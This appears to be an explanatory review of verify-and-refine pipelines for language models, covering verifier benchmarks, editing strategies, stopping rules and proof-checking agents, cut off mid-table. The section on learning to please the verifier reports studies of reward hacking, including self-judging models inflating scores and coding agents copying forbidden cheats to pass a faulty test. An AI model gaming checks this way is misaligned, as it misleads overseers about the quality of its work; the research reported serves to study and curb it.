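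SAFE used less computation than self-checking for the accuracy it achieved. It exceeded 84% accuracy with fewer than 15 model calls per question on average. Allowing more retries greatly increased the computation self-checking used without a comparable gain in accuracy, since the model often failed to identify the faulty step and kept revising along the same wrong line of reasoning. However, SAFE's verifier has to reread the passages at every step. Over 3,000 questions, the system processed 144 million tokens, 100 million of them in the verifier. It avoided recomputing 89% of the total by storing its work on unchanged text.

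These results come from questions whose passages contained all the necessary facts. In a smaller test, Kwon and colleagues removed one essential passage and trained the verifier to report missing evidence and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. Rewording the draft could not have supplied the missing fact, so the most useful report in this case was a request for information.

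### Checks written as code

A program that checks an output gives the same result every time, and a person can read it to see why a draft failed. Proof checkers and formal safety checks such as FormalJudge's are strict examples, but most tasks have no ready-made checker. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a language model to write a checker from examples of outputs labelled right or wrong.

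The model first proposes several small sets of Python functions, each of which tests one property. The system then searches for improvements in repeated steps:

1. It picks a promising set, using a score that rewards agreement with the labels and favours small sets and ones it has not explored much.
2. A model acting as critic studies examples that the set wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected, and suggests changes.
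3. A second call writes up to three revised sets, and the system tests them against the labels.

After 20 such steps, the system keeps the set that agrees best with the labels. The final sets had one to six functions. The largest improvement was on a benchmark of multi-step function calls, where the F1 score for predicting correctness rose from 30.1 to 85.1.

That figure comes from the same labelled outputs that guided the search, so it probably overstates how well the checks work elsewhere. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same functions to another model's outputs, the score was 49.7 both before and after the search. Other sets transferred much better. The best one for instruction-following scored 81.5 on the original outputs and 79.5 on the new model's.

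The code also depends on a language model to extract the fields that the functions read, such as the final answer, so an extraction error can produce a wrong verdict. The best set for AIME, a mathematics competition, compares the answer with a "reference answer" field and rejects the draft if that field is empty. A verifier trained on reference solutions can later work without them, but this check needs a reference answer each time it runs. For a new problem that has none, the check rejects every draft unless the extracting model fills the field with a guess.

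Some checks test only for a sign of error. Such checks can help decide which drafts to reject but still be a poor guide to fixing them. For example, the best set of checks for programming includes one that rejects code with comments such as "probably" or "let's try". Those words may well be more common in wrong programs, but a refiner could pass the check by deleting the comment and leaving the bug.

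Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave the functions to GPT-4.1 as tools and told it to use at least one before answering. They tested it on the same four benchmarks that had guided the search. Accuracy rose by 17.0 points on instruction-following, from 34.7% to 51.7%, and by 1.6 to 6.6 points on the other three. Instruction-following may have improved more because instructions about format or length are easy to test in code and easy to act on.

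### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can accept a bad draft, which is then released unrepaired, or reject a good one, which the refiner may then make worse. Even a harmless rewrite takes time and money, and repeated false rejections can lead the system to withhold a good answer.

How strict a verifier should be depends on the task. John's verifier should be strict because he cannot take back a leak, while a strong generator answering routine questions needs a verifier that raises few false alarms.

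Making a verifier stricter usually means it accepts less invalid work but rejects more valid work, while a better verifier makes fewer errors of both kinds. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found each pattern when changing the software a model worked in. Moving Qwen3.7 Plus to OpenAI's Codex raised the share of invalid work it rejected from 82.6% to 92.1%, but lowered the share of valid work it accepted from 57.6% to 34.0%. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 to Anthropic's Claude Code raised both rates.

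### How reliable are current verifiers?

VerifierBench tests whether AI agents can write programs that check other agents' work. For each of 222 tasks, the agent receives the instructions and the environment but no examples of right or wrong solutions. Yin and colleagues then ran these verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included alternative valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

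All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, with rejection rates of 79–96% and acceptance rates of 21–70%. GPT-6-astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. The acceptance rate depended heavily on the type of task, averaging 79.2% for checks of individual function calls, 40.2% for changes to software, and 27.7% for tasks that depend on a series of actions or the resulting state of an environment, such as a simulated bank.

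Suppose a pipeline had a verifier with GPT-6-astra's average rates and a generator whose drafts were right 80% of the time. The verifier would accept about 55% of the drafts, and 98% of those would be right. It would reject the other 45%, but more than half of those would also be right. Such a verifier is useful for deciding what to release without further checking, but its rejections are weak evidence that a draft needs changing.

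In practice, the false rejections would be unevenly spread. Among the nine models with detailed records, 88–96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task, valid or not. With such a verifier, the loop can never accept a solution for that task, however good the refiner is.

One of these failures involved a bank customer who wanted to close a credit card account. The verifier had a list of permitted operations, but the agent that wrote it had left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the hidden cases included this lookup, so the verifier rejected them all. The agent's own test solution did not include the lookup, so it could not have exposed the problem. The test also never passed, because the agent had used up its allowance for running code.

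Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers in detail. In eight cases, the agent had tested only solutions that fit its own mistaken assumption, and in the other eight it submitted the verifier without ever seeing a valid solution pass. The researchers recommend tracing every check to a stated requirement and testing variations that the task allows, but they did not measure how much this would help. As a simple precaution, a pipeline could reject any verifier that has not accepted at least one solution known to be good.

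Verifiers that come with established benchmarks also fail. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of confirmed faults in the source material. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Some work has no definite right answer, so the only standard is expert judgment. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. In the final test, models pick the preferred proposal in each of 92 pairs. For each pair, one researcher was confident in both scores and rated the preferred proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

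The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. The order in which a model saw the two proposals could change its stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions advised against this.

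The human figure is also an estimate, because Baig and colleagues often had no second researcher who had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from different people. Where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but on only 50 pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used few tokens and had no web search. More time and better tools might change both figures.

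## What should the refiner change, and when should the loop stop?

When a verifier rejects a draft, the refiner can edit the flagged passage, rewrite the whole text, or discard the draft and start again. In John's email, only a few lines about Emily are at fault, so cutting them is enough. A full rewrite would also reword the descriptions of the two therapy methods, which were fine, and each change could introduce a new error, much as Qwen2.5-7B broke working programs when forced to rewrite them. Starting again, as Aletheia does with critically flawed proofs, suits drafts whose basic approach is wrong.

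### How much of the draft to change

An edit can fix a fault but lose what the writer meant. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two editors on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. It reports each editor's attribution score, which measures how well sources support the text, and how often the editor preserved the original intent. EFEC, a model trained to correct factual errors, did better on attribution alone, with a gain of 12.9 points, but preserved the intent in only 16% of cases. RARR, which looks up evidence and changes as little as it can, gained 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

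*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that asking an ordinary model to retry its code rewrote a median of 98 to 123 tokens, depending on the benchmark, while a more targeted method edited 12 to 35. That method needs a diffusion model, which can revise any part of a program while generating it. Designers can also keep an ordinary model's edits small by restricting what it may return. *GNNVerifier* (2026) does this for plans that call a series of software tools. Its verifier scores the risk of each step and each link between steps, and the refiner may edit only the risky ones. The refiner must return a short list of permitted edits, such as replacing the tool at a risky step, and the system applies only those.

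Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of judging a text from the effect of rewriting it in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*. In the systems they studied, one model summarises retrieved documents and a second model, the reader, answers a question from the summary. They tested three versions of a verifier placed between the two models. The hard version deletes or rewrites unsupported claims, the soft version keeps every claim and tags the doubtful ones, and the label-only version marks each sentence as supported or unsupported without changing its wording.

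The table gives the reader's F1 score on 1,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages.

| Verifier | Qwen2.5 models | Qwen3.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.480 |
| Hard rewriting | 0.440 | 0.578 |
| Soft tags | 0.356 | 0.459 |

Hard rewriting lowered scores by about six points with Qwen2.5 but raised them by almost ten with Qwen3.5. In a separate Qwen2.5 run, label-only verification avoided most of the loss, so Li and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the rewriting rather than the judging. They did not report a label-only run for Qwen3.5. Soft tags kept all the text but did worst with both families, so keeping the text does not guarantee a good result.

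The main experiment in the same work suggests a possible cause of the loss. When Li and colleagues deleted the correct answer from a summary, the reader's F1 fell by 28 to 64 points more than when they deleted a random phrase of the same length. A verifier that cuts or rewords the only sentence containing the answer would do similar harm, though Li and colleagues did not test whether this explains the Qwen2.5 result. Labels are also useful only when someone downstream can act on them. For example, a label on John's email would leave Emily's treatment in the message.

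*When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines small edits with a decision about whether to edit at all. The paper covers questions about company accounts, where a draft often attaches a correct figure to the wrong item. In one example, the draft swaps two figures from a filing. A general check confirms that both figures appear in the filing and does not correct the swap.

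Their method, Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR), works in four steps:

1. It estimates what share of the required facts the draft has missed or got wrong.
2. It returns the draft unchanged if that share is below h/(g + h), the break-even rule from earlier, restated for errors and measured on individual facts.
3. Otherwise it picks a specific check, such as which value belongs to which column, and points the model to the relevant sentence or table cells.
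4. It permits one kind of edit, either adding a missing fact or replacing a local error.

Guo and colleagues compared CAR with four alternatives, averaging results over three benchmarks and three open models. One alternative, CoVe, answers verification questions from the evidence alone before it revises the draft.

| Method | Missed facts recovered | Correct facts damaged | Extra calls per question |
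|---|---|---|---|
| One general check and revision | 8.1% | 6.7% | 1 |
| Three reviews and a majority vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 3 |
| CoVe | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4.0 |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 3.6 |
| CAR | 14.6% | 2.1% | 1.5 |

At these rates, the general check improves drafts overall only if they get fewer than about 55% of the facts right, while RARR improves them up to about 85%. RARR has no rule for skipping drafts, so its low damage rate suggests that small edits limit damage even without one. When Guo and colleagues removed parts of CAR in two of the nine settings, they found that locating the evidence and limiting the edit contributed most. CAR used 56% more tokens than the general check, but at least 35% fewer than the other three methods. It also needs hundreds or thousands of labelled questions for each dataset and model, which many developers won't have.

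Designers can also divide the refiner's work by type of fault. In *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems*, Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues (2025) use separate refiners to correct facts, match the user's profile and keep the conversation coherent. A planner chooses which refiners to run and in what order, and passes on its reasons. The method beat single-refiner and debate systems on three conversation datasets, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. However, each refiner rewrites the previous one's output, so a later refiner could undo an earlier correction.

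### Whether to revise, and whether to keep the revision

A pipeline can guard against bad rewrites by leaving sound drafts alone or by comparing each revision with the original draft. *The ART of LLM Refinement* (Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, ART, that does both with two small trained models. The Asker breaks the problem into questions and triggers a revision if the draft leaves any of them unanswered. The Truster then compares the draft with the revision and keeps the one it ranks higher.

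In one of their problems, a shopper has a $43 bill, $4 in rewards and a coupon worth twice the rewards. The draft subtracted only the $8 coupon and answered $35. The model approved this answer when it checked its own work. The Asker's questions covered the rewards and the coupon separately, and subtracting both gives $31.

The results below are for ChatGPT on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The Asker and the Truster each have 13 billion parameters.

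| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 77.7% | 73.6% |
| ChatGPT refines its own draft | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| ChatGPT refines, then picks a version | 78.9% | 74.9% |
| Asker decides when to refine | 82.2% | 75.8% |
| Asker and Truster | 82.6% | 75.9% |

Most of the gain came from deciding when to refine. On StrategyQA, choosing between the original and refined answers recovered 4.4 points when ChatGPT had refined without help and made its answers worse. When the Asker had already screened the drafts, the Truster, which makes that choice, added at most half a point. Shridhar and colleagues note that it is hard to rank two factual claims without knowing which is true. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked when the system revised about 30–35% of drafts, and revising all of them could give lower accuracy than revising none.

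The Asker's questions were essential. When Shridhar and colleagues trained the Asker to give only a yes or no, it never chose to refine. They took the training questions from the datasets, but for most tasks a developer would have to generate them.

The value of comparing versions depends on how well the judge tells repairs from damage. If the judge accepts a share b of the repairs and a share a of the damaging revisions, the repair rate falls from g to g × b and the breakage rate from h to h × a. With the earlier illustrative rates of 30% for repair and 4% for breakage, a judge that is right 80% of the time in both cases lowers them to 24% and 0.8%, which raises the break-even point from 88% to about 97%. A judge that guesses at random halves both rates and does not change the break-even point.

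*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies this safeguard in every round. One model writes feedback, revises the answer and compares the two versions. The loop keeps the revision only if the model judges it better, and stops at the first rejected revision or after ten rounds. The method was designed to improve training data, but the loop would work the same way before release.

Cayir and colleagues compared Refine-n-Judge with a loop that had no judge. With one or two rounds, GPT-4 rated neither method clearly better. With more rounds, it chose Refine-n-Judge up to 72.5% of the time. When the loop had a judge, the fifth version beat the second in 81% of comparisons, but without a judge it did so in only 33%.

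GPT-4 also picked Refine-n-Judge's answers over the best of ten fresh answers 98.4% of the time. The two methods used a similar number of calls, since an average Refine-n-Judge run took 3.4 rounds of three calls each. The 98.4% figure probably overstates the improvement, because the loop revises answers for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and GPT-4 may pick answers with those qualities whether or not the content is better. On a task with right and wrong answers, making acronyms from titles, the loop scored 81.2%, compared with 74.8% for a single fresh answer.

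The judge was least reliable when the loop stopped. Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons with the versions in random order. The judge always preferred the first revision to the original, but its consistency fell to 80% within four revisions and to about 50% on the final revision, which it had originally rejected. If the last two versions are equally good, choosing between them at random does no harm. They suggest having several judges vote or bringing in a different model late in the run.

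### Should the critic and the refiner be different models?

In *MAMM-REFINE*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared single models with pairs at each step of a pipeline that detects unsupported sentences in a summary, writes a critique of each one, and refines the summary. They used summaries of interviews and meetings in which people had marked the unsupported sentences and explained the errors. For each step, they tried GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, two copies of either, and one of each, with the pairs discussing for up to ten rounds. Newer models have superseded both and may not rank the same way.

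A pair of different models was best at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones. On meetings, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind of sentence) was 80.2%, against 77.7% for Claude alone. On interviews, it was 74.3%, against 72.7% for Claude alone. Two copies of the same model did no better than one; on meetings, two copies of Claude scored 76.1%.

Claude was better than GPT-4o at critique, the step that explains each error. When Wan and colleagues told the models which sentences were wrong, Claude working alone identified the same error as the human annotators 98.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 95.1% of the time. When the models had to rely on the best detector, no method got above 69.5%, mostly because about 29% of the errors went unreported.

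GPT-4o was better than Claude at applying critiques. Given the same critiques, GPT-4o raised the summaries' score on MiniCheck, an automatic measure of whether the source supports each sentence, from 78.3 to 84.6, while Claude raised it to 82.8.

Wan and colleagues also compared two ways for a pair of agents to work together. In free generation, each agent rewrites its own text after reading the other's. In reranking, the agents choose among existing texts. For critiques, two GPT-4o agents matched the human explanation 69.5% of the time with reranking and 62.1% with free generation. For refinement, free generation scored 0.3 points higher than reranking with two GPT-4o agents, but 3.4 points lower with two Claude agents. Reranking also takes less compute and lets the agents detect when they agree.

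The final recipe uses a mixed pair of agents to detect, two Claude agents to critique and two GPT-4o agents to refine, with reranking in the last two steps. The table shows MiniCheck scores on three sets of summaries and one set of long answers to questions.

| Pipeline | MediaSum (interviews) | MeetingBank (meetings) | UltraChat (dialogues) | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
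| GPT-4o rewrites directly | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o in all three steps | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Claude detects and critiques, GPT-4o refines | 78.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Full recipe | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |

Splitting the work into steps mattered more than mixing the models. Direct rewriting made two of the three sets of summaries less faithful, while GPT-4o alone improved all three when it detected and critiqued first. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude for detection and critique changed the scores by −0.5 to +0.8 points. The full recipe beat the GPT-4o pipeline by 0.8 to 3.2 points, but none of those differences in MiniCheck score was statistically significant on the summaries. The case for using different models is therefore modest, and strongest for detection.

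The choice of verifier may matter more than whether it differs from the refiner. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested all 16 pairings of four models as judge (the verifier) and planner (the refiner) on recorded sequences of household actions that contained mistakes. Changing the judge moved the F1 score for finding faulty actions by 10 to 17 points, while changing the planner moved it by 3 to 4. Gemini 2.5 was the best judge with every planner, including itself. Because the score measures error-finding, the judge would naturally affect it more than the planner does.

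### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop at the first acceptance, but then the released output is only as reliable as a single verdict. Requiring several acceptances in a row is stricter. Suppose 70% of drafts are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. One check passes 78% of drafts, and 81% of those are correct. Requiring three independent acceptances raises the correct share to 93% but passes only 55% of drafts. Repeated calls to the same model are rarely independent, so a verifier that misses an error once may well miss it on all three checks.

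The loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, and several studies suggest that this number can be low. In the household experiments, the loop ended when the judge had no more objections or after five rounds. It settled 62% of sequences within one round, 89% within two and 96.5% within three. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), the first revision produced most of the gain and results usually levelled off by the second or third.

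*GIER* (2025) found the same pattern, and also found that further rounds can make outputs worse. When models gave reasons for their verdicts on scientific claims, the share of the relevant evidence they cited rose by 8.3%, 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.1% in successive rounds, then fell by 0.9%. The verdicts did not become more accurate. On questions about privacy policies, the models found more of the relevant sentences each round but also included more irrelevant ones.

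The right cap on turns depends on the task. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn conversations and found that ideas and code improved in the early turns. In mathematics, late turns still helped if the prompts asked the model to elaborate on its reasoning.

A third rule is to stop when another round is no longer worth its cost. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, work this out for a loop that always keeps its best version. Let x be the best score so far, from 0 to 1, β the value of a perfect score, and c the cost of a round. The value of being at score x after k rounds is

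Vₖ(x) = max{βx, −c + E[Vₖ₊₁(x′)]},

where x′ is the best score after the next round and E is the expected value. The first term is the payoff from stopping now, and the second is the payoff from continuing and then making the best choice later. Looking just one round ahead, the loop should continue if β times the expected rise in the score is greater than c. A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent, so if a perfect program is worth $1, the expected rise has to be above 0.01. High scores leave less room for improvement, so the rule amounts to stopping once the score passes a threshold.

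Hammar and colleagues ran three models for ten rounds on 50 programming tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. They scored each program by running it and measuring its speed and memory use. A loop that relies on a language model's scores would have a weaker basis for choosing the best version.

Without a trustworthy score, a system can stop revising when the text stops changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) ends the loop when the meaning has barely changed for several rounds in a row, and *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) recommends a similar rule after finding that repeated revisions settle quickly. Both rules save model calls, but a stable answer can still be wrong, like the broken programs that models kept returning in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*.

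A language model can also decide when to stop. In *TUMIX* (2025), agents with different tools see one another's answers and revise their own. After at least two rounds, asking a language model whether to stop worked better than stopping when the majority answer stayed the same for two rounds or relying on confidence scores. Later rounds rarely raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it because the agents discarded correct answers.

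### Learning to please the verifier

A longer loop also gives the refiner more chances to find changes that raise the verifier's score without doing what the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. During training, a verifier's scores can rise while accuracy stays flat. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap within a single conversation, without any training.

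In one study, a single model acted as both author and judge over five rounds of editing 23 college application essays. People with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising.

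The shared history seems to have caused the gap. A second copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, even just one, but was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It was also smaller with GPT-4, whose later essays did improve according to human readers. Pan and colleagues did not test different models in the two roles. Their results support giving the verifier a fresh context with only the task and the current draft.

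Rejected drafts can also influence later ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass that test only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. They could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

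Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record also cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

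All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with checks that no honest solution could pass, so the rates would probably be lower with sound checks. But unsound checks are common, and a refiner facing one of the VerifierBench verifiers that rejected every solution would be in much the same position as Vaid's agents.

A pipeline can delete rejected attempts from the history that later calls see, or it can explain what was wrong with them. Vaid tested explanations. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. The warning worked far less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after reading it, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

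## What have these pipelines achieved in mathematical proof?

Each step in a proof should follow from what came before, so a verifier can quote the step where a proof fails, and a second check can test the objection. For example, a proof might rely on the claim that if A > B and C > D, then A − C > B − D. Setting A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0 shows that this is false. The quoted step gives the refiner a place to start, and the second check lets the system discard a mistaken objection before the refiner acts on it. Strictness also does less harm here than in most writing, because a system that wrongly rejects a sound proof can try again.

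### The Olympiad pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested this approach on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six proof problems for school students. One model plays every role under different prompts, without web search or code. Each run has six steps:

1. The model writes a first solution. The prompt puts rigour above reaching the final answer, and asks for partial results if the model can't finish.
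2. The model reviews and improves its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one call and almost always used them up in step 1, so this step gives it more room to finish.
3. The verifier goes through the solution line by line and reports each fault with a quotation. Its prompt forbids it to fix anything.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes complaints that are wrong.
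5. The model corrects the solution, which then returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

Huang and Yang repeat the whole procedure from a fresh start until a run succeeds.

The verifier sorts faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step's conclusion may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. After a critical error, it skips whatever depends on that step but still checks independent parts, such as other cases in a proof by cases. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion and continues checking. One report can therefore cover faults throughout the proof.

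Requiring five acceptances lets fewer flawed proofs through but also rejects more correct ones. The pipeline can tolerate these rejections because it can start again. An error that the model consistently overlooks could still pass all five checks. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it missed them.

### What the Olympiad comparison controls for

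The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite results from MathArena, which tests models on recent competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

The comparison uses the same models and problems for both methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest, so they could not have seen the problems in training. GPT-5 came out afterwards, but any advantage from that would have helped both methods.

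The comparison doesn't control for compute. Even a run that succeeds immediately needs at least seven calls (a first solution, an improvement and five checks), and Huang and Yang don't report how many runs, rounds or tokens they used. The grading also differs. Huang and Yang publish the pipeline's proofs in full but describe no outside grading of them. MathArena's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems, so they must include partial credit or averaging. Huang and Yang's paper gives five out of six as 85.7%, but the correct figure is 83.3%.

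In early experiments, Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints to use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

A test on another contest is stronger evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 human contestants, compared with 57.7% and 92nd place for the model alone. The pipeline's extra compute may explain part of that difference.

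All three models failed on Problem 6 of the IMO, which asks for the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid under certain rules. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that no tile can extend across both sides of the uncovered squares. Checking can expose a mistake like this, but the generator must still produce a better approach.

### Aletheia on research problems

Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, revises small faults and restarts after critical ones. It can also use Google Search to check concepts against the literature, which makes unfounded citations less likely, according to InfoQ (2026).

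*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia produced a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, without human intervention. Aletheia also solved four open questions on its own during a study of 700 problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. That study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), used AI verification to narrow the candidates before human experts assessed them. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia claimed 212 solutions, which left experts with a great deal to sort through. The gap between 212 and four is not an error rate, since a valid proof can repeat a published result.

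The FirstProof test shows the errors more clearly. The two versions of Aletheia, which use different base models, offered solutions to the same six problems.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

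Feng and colleagues count six problems as solved, using their own expertise to choose the better solution to each. On its own, version A solved four and version B solved five. All 12 solutions had passed the system's own checks, and nine were correct.

The three failures had different causes. On Problem 7, version A used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without establishing the finiteness conditions that the rule requires. On Problem 5, version B interpreted "slice filtration" in an outdated sense. A verifier that interpreted it the same way could have found every step sound.

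On Problem 8, the experts considered version A's proof inadequate. They found no errors in version B's proof, but disagreed about whether it was detailed enough to be publishable after minor revisions.

Problem 7 also took about ten times more computation than the researchers had previously seen. The generator took longer to produce a candidate, and the candidate went through more exchanges with the verifier before it passed.

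### From one loop to a graph of checked facts

Rethlas, an open-source agent with its own theorem search engine, runs a generator and a verifier in a loop. The generator keeps its notes and failed attempts from round to round, while the verifier starts fresh each time and receives only the proof and its references. The verifier accepts a proof only if it finds no critical errors and no gaps.

In 2014, the mathematician D. D. Anderson asked whether weak quasi-completeness, a property of certain algebraic rings, always implies a stronger property. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, gave the question to Rethlas, which constructed a counterexample in about 45 minutes. Its first plans made little progress, but its searches led to a technical theorem that made a new plan possible.

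In another case, a strict rule led to a new mistake. Rethlas must quote every outside theorem in full, and a proof about algebraic groups needed one from a copyrighted book. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, written by a developer of these systems, the agent avoided reproducing the book and instead cited a survey on the web, which left out the part of the theorem that the proof needed.

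A single loop also struggles with long proofs. Rethlas pursues one approach at a time, and its generator rereads the whole draft in every round. Danus divides the work among several Rethlas generators, each with a small problem to solve. When a fresh verifier accepts a result, Danus adds it to a graph that records which results depend on which. Other generators can use the result without rereading its proof. If a result turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it and everything that depends on it. A main agent assigns the work but can't itself add results to the graph.

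The developers compared the two systems on a problem about matroids, which generalise the idea of independence in algebra. Rethlas produced three drafts, none of which passed its own verifier. Danus, with seven workers, solved the problem in about five days. It accepted 3,157 facts, 499 of which were needed to prove the main theorem. The example shows that Danus can handle a longer proof, but it is a single case and Danus had far more computing time.

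Errors also accumulate in a large graph. If each accepted fact had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 499 were right would be about 61%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists occasional false acceptances among Danus's limitations. Danus's successor, Pharos, uses stronger models and gives each worker harder problems. In one Pharos run, only four of the 273 verified facts appeared in the final proof.

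### Testing the verifier's complaints

OSVerify divides verification between two agents. A proposer breaks the proof into parts and flags possible errors, and a validator classifies each one as not real, minor or substantial. The proposer can therefore flag many possible errors without each one causing a rejection. The validator does much the same job as the optional review in Huang and Yang's pipeline.

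The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a relatively weak model. Putnam100, Hard2Verify and FirstProof-Eval are sets of valid and invalid solutions.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language-model judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
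| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A score of zero means the judge could meet the 5% limit only by accepting everything. OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so its advantage doesn't come only from extra compute. However, the sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so the limit allows two false rejections on the first and one on each of the others. A few different verdicts could change the scores noticeably.

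With stronger models, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve earlier rounds of checking by other AI systems had found nothing. OSVerify suggested fixes for the three places affected.

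### What natural-language verifiers miss and wrongly reject

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a verifier that must write out the reasoning behind every step of a proof. For each step, it lists the facts taken from the proof, any outside theorems and the routine background needed. It can mark the step verified only if every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. To mark a step flawed, it must identify a specific false statement, invalid inference or misapplied theorem and confirm the fault in a second check. A step that meets neither standard stays open, and the verifier rejects the proof if five further attempts bring no progress.

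Sun tested it on 21 proofs from FirstProof, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The scores below are averages over three trials. A rejection counted only if the verifier also located an actual error.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
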